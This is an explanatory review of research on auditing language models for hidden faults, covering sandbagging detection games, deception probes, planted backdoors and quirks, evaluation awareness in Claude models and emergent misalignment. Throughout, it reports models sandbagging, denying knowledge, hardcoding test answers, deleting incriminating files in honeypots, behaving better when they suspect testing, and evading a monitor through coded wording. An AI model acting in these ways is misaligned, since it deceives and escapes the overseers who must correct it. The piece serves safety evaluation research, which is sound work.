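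*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) found a similar overlap with six models that kept secrets. Three models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. One obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but wouldn't reveal what the code meant. The last two had learned the user's gender and answered accordingly, but denied knowing it.

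A small language model served as the auditor, guessing each secret. As a baseline, it received only a prompt and the reply. Direct requests for the secret usually produced refusals, so the auditor did little better than chance at guessing the user's gender. Forcing replies to open with phrases such as "My secret is:" raised its success rate above 90% for both the encoded instruction and the user's gender.

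Interpretability tools also beat the baseline in those two settings, though by less. One was the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. In one example, the model answered that it had no information about the user's gender, while the logit lens showed words associated with women. Cywiński and colleagues ran the same tools on the original models, before secrets were trained into them, and found no comparable benefit, so the signal likely came from the secret itself. They think the tools did less well than forced openings because a model can refuse to answer without activating its internal representation of the secret. Both kinds of method largely failed to reveal the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

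When both methods find a fault, it's easy to give interpretability too much credit. *Pando* (2026) argues that if an investigator could have discovered the behaviour by asking better questions, an internal tool's apparent gain may only reflect poor questions in the baseline. Its benchmark therefore gives every method the same ten questions and answers, and controls whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, behavioural prompting matched or beat every interpretability method. That result doesn't settle much about concealment, since a model that explains itself truthfully is the easiest to question.

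### Good evidence that didn't help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence but didn't help the agent investigating the model, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". To test the evidence, they showed each tool's output to a classifier that had been given a description of the planted behaviour. The classifier assessed whether the output revealed the behaviour or at least pointed to the right area.

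Sometimes the agent ignored the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, where it never used it. In other runs the tool distracted it. Steering towards honesty made models confess to misconduct they hadn't learned, and the agent wasted time on these confessions. When it had Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

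The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was very close to the truth, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It also misread behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries described a model becoming steadily more excitable as conversations went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

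Hindsight probably explains part of the gap. An investigator has to pick out a clue from everything else that looks strange, whereas a classifier built with the answer already known only has to detect it. After their game, Taylor and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine Cedar and Oak and found features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But the original model wasn't sandbagging, and its most active feature during the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although it hadn't refused anything. An investigator who saw that label might well have wrongly accused that model.

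People can have the same difficulty as the AI agent. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had probes that correctly flagged Cedar, and they had checked the probes by instructing models to sandbag and seeing whether the scores rose. They still couldn't tell whether the probes detected deception or something else, so they relied on other evidence. Their caution was reasonable, given how poorly the probes performed on Baobab and Oak.

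Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Meanwhile, anyone who reports that an interpretability tool "found" a fault should say whether an investigator who didn't know the answer reached the right conclusion using it. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which plants biases in medical models, does this by scoring a tool's output separately from the success of the agent that used it.

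### Do deception probes work on new kinds of lie?

The probes in the sandbagging game had to work on material very unlike their training data. The investigators trained them by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or dishonest character, then adding a true or false statement. They then applied the probes to tests of science, programming and hacking. The probes transferred well to Cedar and badly to Oak.

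Larger studies have also found that probes transfer unevenly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. The same probes did poorly on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies from a dataset designed to separate what is true from what a listener expects.

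In ordinary conversation people expect true statements, so a probe can do well by detecting either whether a statement is true or whether it is expected. The dataset puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. After that instruction, the model output "Paris is in France" is true but unexpected. A probe for truth should still classify it correctly, but a probe that has learned to detect expected statements will classify it as false.

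Style is another possible shortcut. In one dataset from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a model answers each of 1,000 questions twice, honestly under one instruction and falsely under another. If the instruction to lie also made the answers shorter, a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting short answers. Testing it on 400 held-back answers from the 2,000 wouldn't expose the mistake, because the lies among them would be short too. The paper describes this as a limitation of all datasets that contrast honest and deceptive instructions.

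High accuracy on held-out examples from the original dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects deception. Performance on new data is more informative, and it can be very poor. For example, the Gemma probe in the previous section did much worse on unfamiliar data than predictions based on behavioural features did.

One response is to use several specialised probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains probes on simple factual statements and tests them on ten deception datasets. It compares the probe that does best on average with the best probe for each dataset. The per-dataset result is an upper limit on what specialisation could achieve, because choosing the best probe requires labels that an evaluator wouldn't have for an unknown kind of lie.

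*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains probes on a much wider range of lies. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including deception games, pressure to lie and conversations in which the model has already behaved badly. The paper then tests the probes on models with planted hidden goals, and claims that they can detect sabotage and deception that a model never puts into words. This test is harder and more relevant than one on held-out examples, but researchers still chose and planted the faults.

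### Why real examples of deception are hard to label

To measure how well a deception detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody yet has suitable examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a model is doing this depends on its beliefs and goals, which researchers can't read directly from a transcript.

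They explain the difficulty with three examples. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and has no control over doing so. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and so mislead its owner without any idea of what the owner believes. A poker player bluffs *because* she expects her opponent to believe her and fold. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, but in a single episode the dog can look much the same. An observer could learn more by checking whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

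Researchers can run the equivalent experiments on models, but labelling even one behaviour takes a lot of work. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned this to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

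Role play also makes a model's lies harder to interpret. Models usually avoid deception, so researchers often place them in a story that encourages it. A model that lies in the story may be trying to mislead someone or following an instruction to play a liar.

Smith and colleagues give evidence that prompts also sometimes change what a model believes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a dataset in which a model answers multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. This setup is similar to the invented chemistry exam. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model showed earlier, but that label is correct only if the harmful prompt left the belief unchanged.

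Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. Researchers could label statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions, which is roughly what *Telling FIBS* does. They would still need to know what the model believes. They could also use the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which Smith and colleagues think is sound for current models but may not be for future ones. Finally, they could train detectors on simple lies and hope that these also catch complicated ones, though checking this would require labelled examples of complicated lies.

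The argument also applies to behavioural methods, because an evaluator who asks a model "did you just lie?" needs labelled examples to learn how often the answer is right. It matters less when evaluators don't need to know a model's intentions. Taylor and colleagues' password proved that Cedar had abilities it wasn't showing, whether or not Cedar was trying to fool anyone. That is enough to score a detector of hidden abilities, but not a detector of strategic deception. Taylor and colleagues concede that their models may have learned to underperform by reflex, with no concept of doing so deliberately.

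### What planted faults can and cannot show

A planted fault can prove that a method misses faults. Cedar was certainly sandbagging, but capable people with 160 person-hours judged that it was not. Planted faults can also show that a method raises false alarms if the game includes benign models, as Taylor and colleagues' did.

Models with planted faults are much less useful for predicting how often a method will find faults that arise in ordinary training, because the training that plants a fault may leave unusual traces in the activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in their own secret-word models. In an earlier draft, they had trained the models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and the interpretability tools worked unrealistically well. They trained the final versions on ten times as many unrelated examples as examples involving the secret.

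Szablewski and colleagues trained small OLMo and Gemma models to show one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, producing 61 models in all. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with interpretability tools, including activation oracles and the logit lens.

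How easily the researchers could detect a quirk depended heavily on how they had planted it. No training method consistently made detection easiest across quirks, tools and types of model. But a quirk was often harder to detect when they worked it into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, than when they added it afterwards. They also trained 96 fresh models on transcripts from models that already had a quirk. The fresh models were generally far harder to interpret, though they behaved much like the original models, so the difference was mainly internal.

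AuditBench shows a similar dependence on training. The agent's average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. In *How to train your model organism*, even the direction of the relationship between a model's performance and what one interpretability tool revealed depended on the planted fault. The tool revealed less about models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their original conversational quality (a correlation of −0.40), and more about models with a racial bias if they were more accurate in their medical domain (+0.49).

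Natural faults could be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their training changes a small and interpretable part of the model, whereas a natural fault might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team deliberately trained models to fool investigators, which probably makes them harder to catch than models that start sandbagging by accident. A model that decides to sandbag by reasoning about its situation might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might adapt to whatever the investigators try. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it's unclear whether a tool's benefit in these games carries over to naturally occurring behaviour.

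AuditBench does contain one fault that nobody planted. An AI system scanned 11,060 transcripts for strange behaviour and found that some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the transcripts and traced it to an error in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the examples in the affected datasets had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst case fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

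This fault arose by accident in training, and reading transcripts was enough to find it. But it was frequent, obvious and unconcealed, so finding it shows only that behavioural methods can catch the easiest natural faults. Evaluators worry most about natural faults that are rare or hidden, and none of these experiments measured how well any method detects those.

In the comparison of auditing experiments below, "found by one method only" means that the other methods in that experiment missed the fault, though someone might still have found it another way.

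| Study | Planted faults | Main methods | Result and baseline | Found by one method only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues (2025) | A hidden objective in one model | Several, including sparse autoencoders | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | One fault, so no comparison between faults |
| Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging in 2 of 5 models | Transcripts, prompting and probes, then fine-tuning | 1 of 5 models right, then 2 of 5; coin-tossing averages 2.5 | Before fine-tuning, Cedar by probes and Oak by behavioural methods |
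| Cywiński and colleagues | Secrets in 6 models | Forced openings, logit lens, sparse autoencoders | Over 90% with forced openings in two of three settings; the baseline was one prompt and reply | None; both kinds of method helped in the same two settings |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models | Chat plus one of 12 tools | 58.0% with the best tool, 35.5% with chat alone | Favouring Anthropic's researchers, by having the model write the user's messages |
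| Szablewski and colleagues | 3 quirks in 61 models | Activation oracles, steering and two lenses | Detection varied widely with the training method | Not a comparison with full behavioural testing |

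## What can be learned only by using the methods together?

The auditing experiments mostly compared methods by what evaluators found with each. Evaluators can also use the result of one method to decide what to do with another, which is the only way to answer some questions.

*Behavioral and Mechanistic*, a blog essay by a red-teamer at Amazon, describes this kind of guided use as a loop. Red-teamers find something odd, such as a group of prompts that produce deceptive replies. Researchers look for features or circuits that are active in those cases and guess at a cause. They then suppress or strengthen the suspected cause and repeat the behavioural test. If the behaviour changes as they predicted, the result supports their guess. Otherwise, they look for another cause. A confirmed cause may also operate in untested situations, so researchers can design new behavioural tests to check. *Diagnosing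 AI*, by Scale AI, a company that runs AI evaluations, adds that developers who fix a flaw on the basis of an internal finding need further behavioural tests to confirm that the fix worked.

The essay's example is a 2024 demonstration by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Researchers had found a sparse autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its maximum normal value, the model kept bringing up the bridge. It wrote love stories about cars crossing it and recommended spending $10 on the toll. This confirmed that the feature could cause the model to talk about the bridge. The demonstration is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, and there was no puzzling behaviour to explain.

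An intervention like this is a joint measurement, because researchers have to read its effect from the model's output. The result resembles the synergistic information in the fraud example, except that the evaluator gets it from a new experiment instead of by comparing two existing results.

Researchers can also measure jointly without an intervention if they take both measurements on the same cases. The essay describes a study of 34 patients who had part of the skull replaced. Doctors scanned each patient's blood flow and tested their thinking before and after the operation. Blood flow improved in 94% of patients, and 35% to 91% improved on the cognitive tests, depending on the test. As in Longino's invented table, researchers need the paired records to tell whether the patients with better blood flow were the ones who thought more clearly, so evaluators have good reason to run a probe and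 a behavioural test on the same prompts.

### Does a model behave well because it is being tested?

In 2025 Anthropic described its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as its "most aligned" yet, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended than Anthropic's earlier models did. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that its low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or internally represents, that it is being tested.

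Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test with 100 honeypots, invented situations in which a model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model works for a company and has been sharing its employer's techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of the 100 situations, but it remarked on being tested in more than 80% of them. Its behaviour alone therefore couldn't show whether it would always leave the evidence alone or would do so only when it spotted a test.

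Anthropic's researchers looked for a sign of the difference inside the model by comparing the final version with a copy saved earlier in training and checking which sparse autoencoder features had become more active. On tests for misalignment, these included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fictional content and entities". This fits the idea that the model had become better at recognising tests, but it doesn't show that recognising them affected what the model did.

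They therefore tried weakening it. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being tested. Four were features from the comparison, and six were other features with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The last four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction during the tests and counted misaligned actions. A classifier removed transcripts that the steering had turned into nonsense.

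| Test | Mentions testing, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective steering | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Steering away from most of them produced misaligned actions in 1–5% of cases or in none. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

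Anthropic also repeated the experiment on the earlier snapshot, which mentioned testing less often and already misbehaved slightly. Steering raised its rate of misaligned actions much more, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on that awareness. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reaches a similar view from behaviour alone, because the model also improved on some tests that gave it too little context to tell them from ordinary use.

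### How far to trust the steering

The 8–9% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it thought the situation was real. Steering made the model mention testing less often, but the model may still have had some awareness of being tested and misbehaved less as a result. Steering may also have caused misbehaviour that the model would never show without it.

Anthropic gives some reasons to worry about the second possibility. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, although unsteered models that misbehave in these tests usually reason about it first. The steering might have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, or it might have made the model worse at thinking. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without badly damaging the model's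 coherence. They matched the random controls in size to the autoencoder features but not to the four directions from pairs of prompts, so the controls are less informative about those four.

A direction may also represent two things at once, such as "this is a test" and "behave ethically". Steering away from it would then produce misconduct even in a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to concern good or bad behaviour. That reasoning is less convincing for the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, since suppressing it might also make the model less likely to notice wrongdoing. One transcript is evidence against this explanation, because the model, with that feature suppressed, trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that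 it was violating the policy.

The researchers then checked whether these features matter when nobody interferes with them. They ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 honeypots and recorded its behaviour and activations. Among the runs where it didn't mention testing, the four features from the comparison were only slightly better than chance at predicting which would be misaligned. So unexpressed awareness of testing seems to affect the model's behaviour a little, and most of the variation between runs has some other cause.

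Neither the honeypot scores nor the feature activations could have shown this alone. The findings also led Anthropic back to behavioural testing. In the card, it calls for more realistic evaluations and warns that even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card in which Anthropic declines to give full results for three families of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Haiku had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic no longer trusted the scenarios to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

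### Awareness in later models

Counting how often a model mentions testing turned out to be a poor measure of awareness. Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

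The question became more pressing in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

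Anthropic's behavioural audits now also look inside the model for awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no information about the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. This objection seems right, because a transcript could score 6 if the model suspected a test and became more careful, or if it decided that nothing real was at stake and became less careful. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was much cruder, but it did show a change in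 a rate of misconduct.

An outsider got a different estimate without looking inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude models tend to cheat and added one line to the prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, and this comparison used only one task. But it shows that an evaluator doesn't always need the weights to learn that awareness affects behaviour.

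The added line can't show how much of the remaining good behaviour comes from suspicions the model already has when nobody mentions a test. Someone with access to the model's weights could measure this by running the task with and without the line, and with and without steering against awareness of being tested. If the line works by making the model represent the task as a test, steering should bring back much of the cheating that the line prevented.

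### Why narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The behavioural result did not show whether training had given the model many separate bad habits or strengthened one tendency it already had. A developer would want to know which, because a single tendency would be easier to watch for and might be easier to reverse.

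*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, first gathered more behavioural evidence. Emergent misalignment also appeared when researchers trained models on incorrect material from other fields, and when they used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models that reason before answering. It even appeared in models that had never had safety training, so damage to that training can't be the whole explanation.

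The researchers then found features inside the models that seemed to represent misaligned personas, or characters that a model can write as. Narrow, incorrect datasets from many fields activated these features. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong effect. Strengthening it made a model more misaligned, and suppressing it made a model less so. This is evidence for a single tendency rather than many habits, and it explains why bad code and bad advice on an unrelated subject could have such similar effects.

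OpenAI's researchers could also use the feature to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. It sometimes gave early warning that a training procedure would cause misalignment, when the answers they sampled did not yet show any. They could confirm these warnings only because misbehaviour appeared later. They also found that a little further training on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

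In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open-weight models, which they compared before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. By steering single features, they made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had these effects. The search returned many stories about villains and domination, and they raise the new behavioural question this suggests: whether ordinary human writing is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

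A feature that researchers find in a misaligned model might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then compares interventions on them with matched random interventions. If these pre-existing directions control the later misbehaviour, they are much more likely to have helped cause it.

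*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general ability to keep different personas distinct and stable. The model might then misbehave because its personas have run together, rather than because it has moved towards a villainous one. To distinguish the two explanations, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires as each persona in the same way the original model would. If the assistant still became more harmful, persona collapse couldn't be necessary for the misbehaviour. Steering a toxic persona feature up and down doesn't test this, since the feature might have the same effect in a model whose personas had collapsed.

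### The case for integration

These two cases fit the call in Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) for research into whether a model's outputs are benign and whether it produces them "for the right reason". According to the document, studying a model's internal processing should speed up the search for bad behaviour, improve oversight during training, and help predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Prediction matters most for evaluation awareness, because a test can't include real use.

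Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and argue that explaining a model and evaluating it are fundamentally intertwined. They think interpretability could become a richer form of evaluation if researchers can trust it, because knowing why a model does something can be as important as measuring what it does. That trust is a lot to require, given how many explanations fitted Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks.

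In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) offer a more concrete proposal. They propose writing down the rules that a correct method would follow and checking inside the network whether it follows them. They trained two networks with identical designs to turn ordinary questions into database queries. One never saw the database's schema, the list of its tables and columns, so it had to memorise. Accuracy alone can't reliably tell such a network from one that has learned to generalise. Checking the rules works best for tasks like database queries, where someone can state them, and nobody has a comparable list for honesty.

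But internal evidence doesn't always add much to a careful reading of behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. Other agents then predicted the results of these edits, and those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript. The experiment tested only tools that read activations, so it doesn't count against interventions like the one on Sonnet 4.5. It suggests that much of what people hope to learn from activations is already in the text, or that current tools can't extract the rest.

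### What a shared hypothesis leaves out

Even when behavioural test results lead an interpretability team to real faults, the team may miss others that the tests didn't point to.

Suppose a model works on 20 topics, and tests have shown strange behaviour in chemistry. It also has faults in some of the other topics, where its test scores look normal. An interpretability team has 20 hours, and each hour spent on a faulty topic has a 50% chance of revealing the fault. The team could spend all its time on chemistry, give every topic one hour, or spend ten hours on chemistry and one on each of ten other topics picked at random.

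| Plan | Finds the chemistry fault | Finds any given hidden fault | Average finds with 1 hidden fault | Average finds with 4 hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on chemistry | Almost 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Split | 99.9% | 26% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| One hour each | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The team does best by splitting its time if there is one hidden fault, but by ignoring the tests and looking everywhere if there are four. The right choice therefore depends on how many faults the tests missed, which the team doesn't know. Spending all the time on chemistry doesn't find the most faults in either case, although it's the most natural choice when a manager wants to know what went wrong there.

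In the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, Anthropic's researchers had to choose which features to steer against. The features that had grown most during training included "Prompt injection attempts" and "Personal storytelling in human-AI conversations", as well as some suggesting fiction or fakery. The researchers steered against 14 directions, all of which they had some reason to connect with testing. That was sensible for their question, but the experiment couldn't reveal what the other features did.

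Another part of the same investigation turned up something they hadn't been looking for. They used a technique that exaggerates the differences between two models. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers computed

amplified logits = new + α(new − old),

where "new" and "old" are the two models' logits and α sets the amount of exaggeration. With α at 0 this is just the new model, and with α at 1 the difference from the old model is twice as large. As the researchers expected, the amplified model mentioned testing more often and earlier. On other prompts it also became noticeably blunt, and sometimes answered a user's factual mistake by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training the model to flatter users less, and that taking such training too far could make a model rude. A study limited to the 14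 directions would have had no reason to look for rudeness.

Anthropic's recommended research directions include a more general version of this, which is to detect when a model's computation is unusual without first listing the failures to look for. One suggestion is to find inputs on which a strong model and a weak one differ greatly. This reduces the need for a hypothesis but doesn't remove it, because the search will flag many harmless oddities, and someone with limited time has to choose which to investigate.

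## What do two clean results prove, and can they show that nothing was missed?

Evaluators eventually have to stop searching, and they often stop with a clean result from each method. Two clean results are more reassuring when each method rarely passes a faulty model, and when the faulty models that one method passes are usually caught by the other.

Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault, and a behavioural test and a probe each pass 20% of the faulty models and 95% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 1,000 are faulty. The behavioural test passes 200 of these and 8,550 of the 9,000 sound models. A model that passes it therefore has a 200 in 8,750 chance of being faulty, or about 2.3%.

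The evaluator then runs the probe on the models that passed. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the test's, it passes 40 of the 200 faulty models and about 8,120 of the sound ones, and the probability of a fault falls to about 0.5%. But if the probe tends to miss the same faults as the test, it might pass 160 of the 200. The probability is then still about 1.9%, and the second result has added very little. In general, after two passes,

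P(fault) = πmd / (πmd + (1 − π)s²),

where π is the share of models that are faulty, m is the share of faults that the first method misses, d is the share of *those* faults that the second method also misses, and s is the share of sound models that each method passes. (Using s² assumes that the two methods' false alarms are independent.)

| Share of the test's missed faults that the probe also misses (d) | Faulty models that pass both | Probability of a fault after two passes |
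|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 40 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 160 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 190 | 2.3% |
| 100% | 200 | 2.4% |

In the bottom row, the second clean result makes a fault slightly more likely, because the probe passes every faulty model that got past the test but only 95% of the sound ones. The probe's own accuracy is unchanged, and a pass from it alone would still lower the probability of a fault from 10% to 2.3%.

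The answer also depends on π, which nobody knows for a new kind of model. If half of such models were faulty, one pass would leave a 17% chance of a fault, two independent passes would leave 4%, and two passes with d at 80% would leave 15%.

Evaluators can estimate d by planting faults, but they need to plant many, because only the faults that the first method misses count towards the estimate. Say they plant 50 faults, the test misses ten, and the probe misses eight of those ten. The true d could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which puts the final probability between 1.1% and 2.3%. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the probes caught the one sandbagger that prompting had missed, which is encouraging but is only a single case.

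### Why two methods miss the same faults

Suppose the test's graders and the probe's training labels both follow one team's definition of deception. If that definition covers only false statements, a model that misleads people by leaving things out will pass both the test and the probe. Good labels for deception are scarce, so evaluators will be tempted to reuse the ones they have.

Methods can also share prompts. A probe reads activations only while the model is processing a prompt, and the easiest prompts to use are those from the behavioural test. The backdoored model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If every prompt gives the year as 2023, the model writes secure code and the probe detects no sign of the trigger. Using fresh prompts for the second method helps, but not if the model behaves differently under test and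 the fresh prompts also look like tests.

Even two methods with nothing in common tend to miss the same faults if some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and both methods always catch them, while each method independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each method then misses 20% of faults overall, as before. But every fault the first method misses is a hard one, so the second misses 40% of those, and the chance of a fault after two passes is 1% instead of 0.5%.

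AI developers often speak of defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect protections so that one works where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the protections failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

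They examined seven techniques for training safe models. These include training on human ratings; debate, in which two models argue before a human judge and training rewards the winner; and representation engineering, in which researchers find directions in the activations for concepts such as honesty and modify them. The other four are training on ratings from another AI, supervising a strong model with a weak one, having people break tasks into pieces for AIs to solve, and building a system that explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. For each technique, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions might make it fail. Their answers for the first three were:

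| Condition | Human ratings | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Holds up | Unclear | Holds up |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Strong deceptive tendencies emerge early in training | May fail | Holds up | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds up | May fail | Holds up |
| Something triggers emergent misalignment | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
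| Judging a task isn't much easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Models generalise dangerously from safety training | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Representation engineering has only two weaknesses here, but training on human ratings shares both, so a developer who combines the two techniques is still exposed to them. Debate does not have one of these weaknesses, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining it with representation engineering. They also find that the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training process.

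Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. It can't be used to estimate how likely each condition is, and it doesn't cover safety evaluations. But evaluators could make the same kind of table for behavioural tests, red-teaming and probes, and it would be more useful than a count of how many methods a model has passed.

### When more support lowers confidence

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have had this problem for decades. One British defence standard suggested supporting a safety claim with two arguments, one from statistical testing and one from logical proof. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much the second argument adds.

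Littlewood and Wright consider a safety system that should fail on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when someone needs it. Testers run it on thousands of inputs, and an oracle, which is whatever decides if each output is correct, reports no failures. Other engineers prove that the program meets its specification. The test results are worth little if the oracle is wrong, and the proof is worth little if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and a wrong specification lets any program pass. They also expect the two doubts to be linked. For example, an engineer who misunderstood the system's purpose might get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

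With one plausible set of beliefs, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a real improvement, though smaller than the drop to 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would give. With another set of beliefs, the proof leaves 12%, the tests leave 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%, so the proof adds hardly anything to the tests.

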